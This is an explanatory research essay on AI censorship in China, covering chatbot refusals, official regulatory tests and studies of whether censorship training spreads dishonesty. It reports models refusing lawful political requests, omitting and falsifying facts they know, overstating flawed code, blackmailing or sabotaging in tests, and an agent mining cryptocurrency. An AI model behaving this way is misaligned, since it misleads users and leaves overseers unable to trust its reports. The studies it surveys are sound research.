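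Some later work suggests the same. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) compared methods of predicting which Weibo posts censors would remove. BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text, did better than four simpler statistical models. But the study did not vary the amount of repression, so it can't show whether the drop in accuracy that Yang found has shrunk. A leaked database seen by TechCrunch suggests that someone in China is building a censorship system on a large language model, but that doesn't show how well the system works.

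Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, is more sceptical. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, points out that Chinese users keep inventing puns and euphemisms that are very different from what people write on Western platforms. Foreign workers who might label the data often can't understand them, so companies still have human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. Law has an obvious reason to hope that censors will fail, and his argument does not independently confirm Yang's because part of it rests on the same "authoritarian data problem" that Yang described.

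Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in a paper also titled *AI-tocracy*, studied a working automated censorship system in China and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. The system was strongest at profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, so it could be valuable to the police even if it was a poor guide to what people think.

Censorship affects worldwide text too. Baidu Baike, a government-backed Chinese encyclopedia, has more than 27 million entries, while the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million, according to Eddie Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024). In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts trained simple language models on each encyclopedia and found that the models associated words such as "democracy" and "freedom" with very different adjectives. Waight, Yang and their colleagues (2026)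 showed in *Nature* that Chinese state-controlled media can influence the answers of models that Beijing does not regulate. An official who consults a domestic chatbot may get an account even closer to the government's own. The DeepSeek model built into Weibo gives users official narratives on certain topics, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

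Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Yang's experiment on current models, so the size of the effect in 2026 is unknown. It has probably shrunk for dissent that resembles foreign writing, and may have changed little for views that people have stopped expressing anywhere. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a later version of Yang's paper, reports the same findings as the original. His 2024 dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, includes experiments on open-source language models and concludes that authoritarian politics both improves and limits AI as a tool of repression.

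### When a system reports on its own errors

None of these studies looked at reports of AI failures, so we can only infer what their findings mean for such reports. For example, a province might install a language model to read complaints from its hotline, petition office and social media and summarise them for the governor, then move the clerks who used to read them to other work. Suppose the model wrongly filed many complaints about automated decisions as duplicates. Complaints about the model itself would go through it too. The governor's summaries would show fewer people complaining, and he might credit the department that bought the model with an improvement that hadn't happened.

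Nobody in this story has lied or been afraid. Fear would make it worse. Suppose the fault harms n people, each of whom independently complains with probability c, and the model passes on each complaint with probability m. The chance that the governor sees no complaint at all is

(1 − cm)ⁿ.

The table is based on three assumptions: n is 100, the governor initially put the chance of a fault at 10%, and nobody complains if there is no fault.

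| Situation | c | m | Chance of no visible complaint despite a fault | Chance of a fault, given no visible complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People complain freely and the model works | 5% | 90% | 1% | 0.1% |
| People are afraid and the model works | 0.5% | 90% | 64% | 6.6% |
| People are afraid and the model discards most complaints | 0.5% | 10% | 95% | 9.6% |

A governor who believes that people complain freely will treat an empty summary as near proof that all is well. If people are in fact afraid to complain and the model discards most of the complaints they do make, the summary tells him almost nothing. Repairing the model would reduce the chance of an empty summary when there is a problem from 95% to 64%, but getting it near 1% would require citizens to be less afraid.

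A feedback loop like the one Farrell and colleagues describe could then preserve the error. Suppose two AI companies each have 100 failures a year, but the first reports 50 and the second reports 5. A regulator's system learns from these reports and sends 50 inspections to the first company and 5 to the second. If each inspection finds one unreported failure, the known totals become 100 and 10, so the second company still looks ten times safer even though it has 90 failures left to find and the first has none.

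Even with better models, officials would still have to decide how strong a warning must be before they act. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that rulers face this choice with any predictive system, because a lower threshold misses fewer real threats but produces more false alarms. They describe China swinging between tightening and abrupt loosening. The same could happen with AI incidents. If a low threshold catches 90 of 100 serious faults but also flags 20,000 harmless complaints, the officials reading them will soon ask for a higher one.

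The governor could protect himself fairly easily. He could have people read a random sample of the original complaints, or submit fake ones to see whether they reach him. He could also compare the summaries with records of behaviour. If an AI dispatcher sends ambulances to the wrong addresses, hospital arrival times will show it even if no patient complains. But such records are less useful when the state requires people to use a service, because they will keep using it even if it is bad.

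All these checks depend on a source that does not share the system's mistakes. Another AI system may not be enough, because it can repeat the mistake of the system it checks, as one of Anthropic's monitors did with the records of Claude's break-ins. Anthropic still had the original records and other monitors to compare. A ruler who kept only the summaries could not discover the error, and a misaligned system would need to deceive only that ruler.

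## How Chinese language models answer censored questions

Ordinary people and officials now learn about events by asking AI systems. Chinese developers have to make their chatbots comply with political censorship, so a chatbot can withhold information about a public failure from people who ask about it.

### Chatbots and the Jiangyou protest

In August 2025, people in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan province, protested over officials' weak response to a case of teenage bullying, after a video of the bullying appeared online. Police beat protesters with truncheons. Censors removed videos and comments, and by 5 August Weibo was blocking searches about the incident.

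A China Media Project researcher tested several chatbots on their developers' own websites. When the researcher entered "Jiangyou police", Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 immediately replied that they could not answer. DeepSeek's model began typing an answer about the protests, but then the text vanished. Baidu's Ernie responded to "Jiangyou police beat people" with what looked like a prewritten statement that the claim was inaccurate "because police are law enforcement officers who maintain social order".

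Ernie's reply was the most harmful of these because a user who believed it would conclude that nothing had happened. A user who is refused an answer can at least tell that the subject is sensitive and look elsewhere. If a faulty AI system had injured people in Jiangyou and they had protested, the same replies would have hidden the danger from their neighbours.

The chatbots sometimes answered questions about censored events. Internet users had replaced the city's name with "soy sauce", which sounds similar in Chinese, and both Ernie and Kimi gave some information about the "soy sauce bullying incident". Kimi also described in detail how a driver had hit a crowd outside a primary school in Zhejiang province, using WeChat articles that had since disappeared. These examples come from a handful of queries, so they don't show how often chatbots give such answers.

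### What the rules require

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the main articles of China's interim measures on generative AI, which date from the summer of 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A strict official could apply the clause about the nation's image to news of an embarrassing AI failure. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before release.

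*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, describes the test. A company submits 2,000 questions covering several risks, including violations of socialist values. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, and a refusal can count as acceptable. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions, which the companies most likely write themselves. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

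These thresholds make refusal the safe choice on any subject that might be sensitive. A company whose model refuses too many questions about hospital accidents can still pass if the harmless questions in its test are about cooking.

Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it at least once a week, so a chatbot can stop answering questions about an event within days. The CAC continues to check compliance after a chatbot is released. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that 360 had improved its blocking of politically sensitive content.

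### Finding where the censorship happens

A developer can censor a model at several points. It can leave forbidden material out of the training data, so that the model never learns about certain events. It can train the model further to refuse certain questions or give the official line. It can also use separate software to block questions or delete answers. Outsiders see only the reply, so researchers have to infer which method produced it.

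DeepSeek's answer vanished after the model had produced it, which suggests that software outside the model removed it. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) reports another clear sign of outside filtering, this time with Kimi K3. Moonshot's servers rejected 55 of 200 requests to write posts based on claims critical of China and returned an error code, so the model apparently never answered them.

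If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, researchers can run the model on their own computers without the company's software. CEIAS cites a study that did this with DeepSeek-R1 and still found censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to distilled models, which learn from R1's output. A filter on DeepSeek's servers could not censor models running on other computers, so at least some of the censorship comes from training.

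But a downloaded model has no information about events after its training and receives no new censorship keywords. If it couldn't answer a question about Jiangyou, the reason could be missing information rather than censorship.

An experiment by Waight, Yang and their colleagues shows that training data alone can change a model's answers. They took an American model that had seen little or no Chinese state media and trained it on 6,400 state-scripted news items. The retrained model's answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original's nearly 80% of the time (Osmonbekov 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*).

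A model may also refuse a request for non-political reasons, since developers everywhere train models to turn down dangerous requests. To distinguish censorship from safety refusals, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues replaced each sensitive request with a neutral question about whether the model could discuss the topic (*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, 2025). They counted a refusal to answer this question as censorship, because it asked for nothing harmful. They found some censorship in most of the seven models they tested.

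### Pan and Xu's nine models

Pan and Xu's study in *PNAS Nexus* is the most thorough comparison of Chinese and foreign models on factual questions. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had removed from social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, except for Ernie Bot, with which they could not complete that many.

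The table gives approximate results for questions in Chinese. A "completely inaccurate" answer lacked the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested.

| Model | Year tested | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | 2023 | 3% | Not measured |
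| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1% | Not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 0% | 8% |

The difference in refusals is large, but the evidence on accuracy is more mixed. Pan and Xu's statistical analysis found only Ernie Bot and DeepSeek significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5. Their automated measure of accuracy matched human judgments only 83% of the time, so a gap of two or three points means little. In one striking error, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

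All the models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This suggests that Chinese training text, from which censors have already removed a great deal, is probably not the main cause of the Chinese models' higher refusal rates. If it were, asking in English should make most of the refusals disappear. The difference between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes it unlikely that Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 measures took effect. These results suggest that companies were complying with regulation, but Pan and Xu stress that their study cannot prove it. ChatGLM's academic origins, for instance, might also explain why it refused less.

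Several of the questions were about bad news, such as the 2011 protests over lead poisoning in Jiangsu province and over unreliable radiation data. Chinese models refused questions about democracy movements most often, followed closely by questions about ethnic issues and protests. They seldom refused questions about leaders and policies. A chatbot that follows this pattern would be least helpful about failures that had already led to protests.

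### Tests of models from 2026

The newest models Pan and Xu tested date from early 2025, and most are from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then made versions of each that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The four main Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28% of those set in an invented place. General caution can't explain that gap, because the requests were otherwise identical.

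The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to help organise people and 33% of requests to help express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise even when the aim was to support the government. This matches what King and colleagues found on social media, but the models were stricter about criticism than the social media censors were. They refused 42% of requests to express criticism that involved no organising, although three of the four could distinguish such requests from organising 95% of the time when asked to label them. Liu and colleagues point out that refusing these requests deprives the state of information, because rulers learn what is going wrong from the criticism that censors tolerate. The loss may be small, since people can still write a complaint without a chatbot's help.

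Quelle and colleagues asked models to write social media posts based on harmless political facts and on well-documented facts critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote usable posts for 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of the critical ones, and Kimi K3's rate fell from 88% to 24%. GLM 5.2, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), was an exception, with a drop from 99% to 92%. An earlier Zhipu model had refused to discuss Jiangyou on the company's own website, but Quelle and colleagues used an outside service that connects users to many models. Zhipu may censor mainly with software around the model, which could explain the difference.

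Another is that the test was in English. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 places and counted how often official Chinese rhetoric replaced the answer. On the ten most sensitive topics, this happened in 24% of replies in English and 59% in Mandarin. GLM-5's rate was 8% in English and 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's was about 14% in both. The language gap may therefore be larger than Pan and Xu's results suggest, at least for propaganda, which they did not measure separately. CEIAS asked each question only once and had Claude score the replies, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

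Liu and colleagues also found that Chinese models sidestepped 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by pointing the user to official channels, but only 2% in English. A foreign researcher who tests in English and counts only outright refusals will miss much of the censorship that Chinese users experience.

### What DeepSeek left out of its answers

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) calls refusals and error messages hard censorship, and omitting or playing down important facts soft censorship. Soft censorship is harder to detect because the user gets a fluent answer and may not know that anything is missing.

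DeepSeek-R1 displays its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can check whether it leaves material from its reasoning out of the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) describes a test from early 2025 in which the model was asked in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. It gave no answer on only 12. On 72 others, words from the topic appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the answer. This did not happen on any of the 20 topics tested that were unrelated to China.

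To see what a full answer might have looked like, the researchers fed R1's reasoning to a sister model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared the two answers. On topics about particular events, "transparency" appeared only in V3's answer in 52 cases and "fact" in 58. But neutral words such as "dimension" and "core" were missing from R1's answers even more often, so part of the difference is probably style. The 72 cases are better evidence because they compare R1's answer with its own reasoning. They show that a subject can appear in the model's reasoning and still be left out of its answer. They don't show whether this sort of training also makes a model less honest about non-political subjects.

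### American models and restrictive governments

American models also censor some political requests, though no American law requires it. The best measurement comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek in March 2026. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the authorities in ten places. Five of these, including China and Saudi Arabia, enforce laws against criticising those in power. The others include the United States and Taiwan.

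The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of the others. The American models alone averaged roughly 34% and 16%, so DeepSeek's models did not drive the result. Refusal rates varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16%, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% and 1%. GPT-5.2 refused requests about the two groups at almost the same rate, and Grok 4 Fast refused none.

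It is unclear why the models refused. Some cited local laws or the safety of protesters, but the Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. The requests also came from Australia, where those laws do not apply. Laws cannot be the whole explanation, because the models refused requests about Taiwan unusually often, although Taiwan is free. Liu and colleagues found a similar tendency in American models, which refused 23% of political requests set in China but none set in a foreign democracy.

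This caution should matter less to someone looking for facts about a failure, because it affected requests for protest material, while the American models in Pan and Xu's study answered nearly all factual questions. Their answers may still be slanted. Waight and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers about Chinese leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese than in English 84% of the time. China also began blocking ChatGPT in early 2023, so people in China, who most need a second opinion, can't easily get one from it.

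### Questions about failures of Chinese AI

None of these studies reports how Chinese chatbots answer questions about failures of Chinese AI products. The closest evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who detected no censorship on 22 science and technology topics, even though each came from the archive of censored articles. A Chinese chatbot would therefore probably discuss Yuanbao's insults, but it would be less likely to discuss a robotaxi crash that had led to a protest.

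Chinese companies also have a conflict of interest. Each keeps its own private list of blocked keywords, so a developer could add the name of its own faulty product without outsiders noticing. American developers can interfere with answers too, but users could read Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk.

Liu and colleagues' method would make it fairly easy to test whether Chinese chatbots treat domestic AI failures differently from foreign ones. Researchers could ask a chatbot in Chinese about Yuanbao's insults and about a similar failure by a foreign product, changing only the names. They would need to supply a news report with each question, so that a failure to answer could not be due to the chatbot not knowing about the incident. Testing both the version on the developer's website and the downloaded weights could also show whether any censorship came from the model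 or from the software around it.

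## Whether training a model to censor makes it less honest on other subjects

Training a chatbot to deny that a protest happened misleads users about the protest, but it would do much more harm if it also made the model less honest about unrelated matters, such as whether its code works or what it did during a task. Alibaba's researchers learned of the ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining from a firewall and system logs. A developer with less time might just ask an agent what it had done, and would then depend on its honesty.

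The hypothesis is that training a model to say things it has learned are false about one subject makes it more likely to do so about others, including its own conduct. If so, political censorship training would hide some AI failures from developers who want to find them, even if no official suppressed them.

Honesty in this sense differs from accuracy. A model that has learned only the official account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and repeats it is wrong but honest. Researchers therefore have to establish what a model has learned before they can call its answer dishonest. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, give a formal definition. Let M(x) be the model's answer to a neutral question, and M(x′) its answer when the setting gives it a reason to answer differently, such as a sales pitch for a harmful product. If b is what the model has learned, it is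 dishonest when

M(x) = b and M(x′) ≠ b.

### Refusal, omission and false assertion

The habits of refusing, leaving things out and stating falsehoods may not spread equally to other subjects. If refusing spread, the model would turn down harmless requests, and customers would soon complain to its developer.

If a model also omitted facts when reporting on its own work, it could describe nine steps truthfully and leave out the tenth, much as J. Prefecture's propaganda department left complaints out of otherwise accurate reports. False claims are even worse for anyone who relies on the model, because an agent could say that its code had passed a test it had failed.

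Chinese rules do not require developers to train models to make false statements. Refusals can pass the mandatory pre-release test, so a company could in principle comply with a model that never states a falsehood.

### What censored models still know

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that these models contradict what they have learned. Researchers who study AI deception usually have to train a model to lie before they can test ways to detect its lies, which may be artificial. Casademunt and colleagues used Chinese models because their developers had already trained them to hide information.

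The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen Square, Tibet, COVID-19 and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B each question five times and kept the 100 questions that produced the least accurate answers. They used ten of these to adjust their methods and the other 90 for the test.

To establish the facts, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini each question 20 times and split its replies into separate claims. They kept a claim only if it appeared in at least three of the 20 replies and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, confirmed it. This produced more than 1,500 facts. The procedure filters out occasional errors, but two American models could share a mistake or a bias. The results are therefore more reliable on whether something happened than on disputed details such as death tolls.

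The researchers then tried several methods of getting truthful answers from Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Gemini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness and noted whether the answer contradicted any of the facts. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: answers with a false claim | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a false claim |
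|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 37% | 17 | 45% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 52 | 35% | 20 | 36% |
| Examples of truthful answers | 66 | 21% | 26 | 48% |
| Text completion | 63 | 17% | 35 | 29% |
| Honesty training | 52 | 33% | 40 | 37% |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 94 on the same questions and made a false claim in 4% of its answers. A Chinese user would see false claims less often than this gap suggests, because the researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B tended to get wrong.

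Telling the larger model never to lie helped only a little. Filling the conversation with 16 general-knowledge questions that the model had answered correctly worked better. In the text-completion method, the researchers removed the chat format and had the model write the lines of an "Unbiased AI" in a document that contrasted it with a censored Chinese AI. Honesty training used examples on unrelated subjects, including ones in which an assistant admits to having deceived someone. It helped the smaller model most. Over ten answers to each question, the share of facts that this model got right more often than wrong rose from 26% to 73%.

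The two simplest methods also worked on much larger models, although no method removed every falsehood. Text completion raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 15 to 83 and Qwen3.5-397B's from 27 to 76. Truthful examples raised MiniMax-M2.5's score from 27 to 75.

None of these methods gave the models information about the sensitive subjects, so the facts must already have been in the models, and ignorance can't be the main reason for the false answers. It is less clear that the methods made the models more honest. Examples of random small talk and further training on ordinary chat transcripts also helped, so some of the methods may simply have disrupted the censorship.

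DeepSeek-R1 omitted facts more often than it contradicted them. Across ten answers to each question, it never mentioned 49% of the facts. For 25% of the facts, it contradicted the fact more often than it stated it correctly. A test that counts only false claims would therefore miss most of what the model held back.

### Whether a model can recognise its own falsehoods

Casademunt and colleagues also showed each model its own answers as though another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of the untruthful answers and only 8% of the truthful ones. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 86%, not far below GPT-4.1 mini's 92%. The model could therefore usually recognise its own falsehoods.

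The results were worse when the researchers instead asked the models directly whether their last answer had been inaccurate or biased. Qwen3-32B's average fell to 75%. The smaller model flagged only 21% of its untruthful answers, compared with 96% when it judged them as another model's. It also wrongly flagged 52% of its truthful answers, although it gave so few of those that the figure is imprecise.

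This is the closest the study comes to measuring a model's honesty about its own conduct, and the smaller model's result is troubling. But censorship training may not be the cause. Small models may be bad at judging their own answers on any subject, and the researchers had no uncensored version of the same model to compare it with. The study shows that the models kept knowledge they had learned to hide. Because all the questions were political, it doesn't show whether the models are any less honest about other subjects, such as chemistry or a failed software test.

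### Narrow training with broad effects

The main reason to take the hypothesis seriously is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), the model began to say that AI should enslave humans and to give malicious advice on unrelated topics. It did so in about 20% of cases, up from none before the training.

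One proposed explanation is that a model internally represents the character it is playing, and that training on bad examples changes this character as well as the skill being trained. A model that learns to lie about Tiananmen Square might therefore learn to play an assistant that lies on other subjects too.

Hu and colleagues, several of them at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested whether the effect extends to dishonesty. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice. They then measured its honesty with MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. On questions that asked for facts, the model's honesty score fell from 56.9 to 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and from 55.1 to 38.0 after training on wrong medical advice. On requests for disinformation, training on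 insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it.

The researchers' second test, DeceptionBench, compares a model's reasoning with its final answer. Llama was deceptive in 34% of cases after training on severely wrong medical advice and in 22% after training on correct advice. Training on severely insecure code left the rate at 27%, the same as before any extra training.

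Larger models can also become less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial advice lowered the MASK score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 56% to 46%. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction they associated with honesty, the score rose to between 75% and 79%.

These experiments used almost nothing but bad examples, whereas a commercial developer mixes censorship data with a great deal of ordinary text. Hu and colleagues therefore mixed small amounts of wrong medical advice into a standard training set. With just 1% bad examples, the honesty of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B dropped by 25% from its original level, and Llama's dropped by 8%. The two models behaved quite differently on DeceptionBench:

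| Share of bad examples | Llama 3.1 8B: deceptive cases | Qwen2.5-7B: deceptive cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | Not reported |
| 50% | 26.7% | Not reported |

Qwen2.5-7B became steadily more deceptive as the share of bad examples rose. Llama showed no clear trend and was less deceptive with 5% bad examples than with none. A small amount of bad data can therefore matter a lot, but how much depends on the model and the test.

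The effects are also uneven within a single model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how badly it would later do on particular test questions. If the same is true of training a model to censor, researchers might be able to predict which subjects it would affect. Questions about protests in other countries seem more likely to be affected than questions about cooking, but nobody knows how likely questions about a model's own conduct are to be affected.

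Political falsehoods seem to resemble other falsehoods inside a model. Casademunt and colleagues trained a simple detector on the models' internal activity while the models processed harmless statements, for instance about the blue whale, under instructions to be accurate or inaccurate. Without any training on political answers, the detector distinguished truthful ones from untruthful ones with an average accuracy of 71% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for the smaller model, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a model to produce one kind of falsehood could conceivably make it more prone to the other, though a shared internal signal does not prove this.

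There is good reason to doubt the analogy with emergent misalignment. Wrong medical advice harms the person who asked for it, so the obvious thing for a model to learn from it is to play a malicious or careless assistant. An official answer about Tibet resembles millions of sentences in Chinese state media, so a model might learn from it only to talk like a government spokesperson when politics comes up.

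If the hypothesis were right, developers outside China would have to worry too. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* makes the same argument about models that developers train to deny having preferences, suggesting that a model which learns to put policy ahead of accurate self-description in one area may describe itself less faithfully in all of them. This is also an argument by analogy, and the paper does not test it.

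### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is often taken as evidence that censorship damages a model's other work. CrowdStrike, an American security company, downloaded DeepSeek-R1 and gave it 50 programming tasks. It varied one line of the instructions, saying, for instance, that the code was for a financial institution or for a group run by Uyghurs. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the line, for a total of 30,250 requests.

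When prompts contained no politically sensitive details, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always fulfilled. Its reasoning often included a detailed plan for the program just before it refused.

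One example comes close to dishonesty about the model's own work. When asked for payment software for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote code that exposed secret values and would not run, then described it as following "PayPal's best practices". However, models from every country overstate the quality of their code, and CrowdStrike did not count how often R1 did so with and without the political details.

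The published numbers are weaker evidence than the size of the test suggests. Each version of the line produced 250 programs, so 27.2% means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. If the ordinary rate also comes from 250 programs, and all the results are independent, chance would produce a gap this large in about two of 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all had statistically significant effects, which would be better evidence than a single combination. But it gives a flaw rate only for the Tibetan control system. Another AI model judged the code, and its verdicts matched a human's on 91% of a sample of 85 programs.

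CrowdStrike suggests that pro-government training may have taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things, and that this led to worse code through emergent misalignment, but it acknowledges that it lacks the information to know. Another possible cause has little to do with censorship. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), a machine-written summary of CrowdStrike's research, includes the Islamic State among the groups that got worse code. Models generally learn to be wary of terrorists, so R1 may write worse code for anyone it associates with danger. CrowdStrike also sells security products, and finding a hidden flaw in a popular Chinese model is good publicity for them. This doesn't justify dismissing the result, but it is a reason to want an independent replication.

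Even if the result is right, it gives the hypothesis only limited support. R1's code got worse when a sensitive name appeared in the instructions. Without one, its flaw rate was 19%, close to the 16% that Lawfare reports for a Western open model in the same test. If censorship training had made R1 a worse or less honest programmer in general, that gap should have been larger.

### Evidence that the effects stay narrow

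Training that improves a model's behaviour in one setting may do little for it in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found this in Anthropic's models. Older Claude models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional tests that offered them an unethical way to reach a goal. Training one of them on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaved well reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on such scenarios did not reduce misconduct in separate audits that covered other situations.

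Training the model to advise users who faced their own ethical dilemmas did carry over, although this task does not much resemble the tests. It achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour alone.

If bad habits follow the same rule, the effect of censorship training would depend on the training method. Training a model on thousands of stock refusals about Tiananmen Square would probably not change its answers on other subjects. Teaching it a general principle, such as that social stability matters more than accuracy, would be riskier, because the model could apply it to a report about a faulty AI system in a hospital. Nothing published shows which approach Chinese companies take.

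Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model learned new facts about itself better from documents than from chat transcripts. They think that a transcript containing information the model does not yet have could teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about that topic. Official answers that contradict what a model has learned might have the same effect. Even then, Kutasov and colleagues are suggesting a habit of fabricating only on the topic covered in training.

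The behaviour of censored models is also consistent with a narrow effect. Qiu and colleagues found no suppression by DeepSeek-R1 on comparison topics that included artificial intelligence and internet censorship in Iran. In most of the models that Casademunt and colleagues tested, 16 unrelated questions and answers were enough to recover many of the hidden facts. Censorship that is so easy to bypass probably hasn't changed the model's behaviour in general. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested five newer Qwen models on political questions and found that larger models gave deceptive answers less often, so the most capable ones may have less deception to carry over to other subjects.

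Few general honesty scores exist for Chinese models, and they are hard to interpret. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model, was deceptive in 21.7% of cases on DeceptionBench, compared with 26.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. If training a model to censor made it less honest on other subjects, Qwen would be expected to do worse. But the test has only about 180 questions, so the gap is about ten answers, and the two models differ in far more than their political training.

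Some evidence suggests that the effects could be broad. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training to reduce deception and other faults in a model. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models more than four times as large. If the effects of training for honesty can spread, those of training for dishonesty presumably can too.

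### What distilled models inherit

Many people outside China use models distilled from Chinese ones (trained on their output), perhaps without knowing which behaviors carried over. An earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 found that its censorship carried over to distilled models, but it seems to do so only partly. Casademunt and colleagues considered using a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They dropped it because it stated falsehoods significantly less often than R1, possibly because the original Llama was not censored.

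CrowdStrike tested the same distilled model and found that its code often showed even more extreme biases than R1's. The model therefore seems to have lost many of R1's political falsehoods but kept R1's trouble with code for Tibet. If censorship training had caused both problems, they would probably have weakened together. This is somewhat at odds with CrowdStrike's explanation, although the two teams measured different things and an odd instruction may disrupt a smaller model more easily.

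Later research also suggests that a distilled model does not always inherit its teacher's censorship. The AI Incident Database's *Multiple LLMs Reportedly Generated Responses Aligning with Purported CCP Censorship and Propaganda* lists a 2026 Semafor article headlined "Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone". The article describes researchers who asked a DeepSeek model about Uyghur detention camps, were told there was no evidence that the camps existed, and then questioned a model distilled from it.

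A small result from Casademunt and colleagues is more worrying. Training the Qwen models on ordinary chat questions made their political answers more truthful when the training answers came from a standard dataset, but less truthful when DeepSeek had written the answers to the same questions. The questions had nothing to do with censorship, so a developer who screened the data for political content would have found little to remove. DeepSeek's answers may carry some trace of its training, or perhaps their style merely triggered behavior the Qwen models had learned in their own training. Either way, the effect ran from harmless subjects to political ones, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

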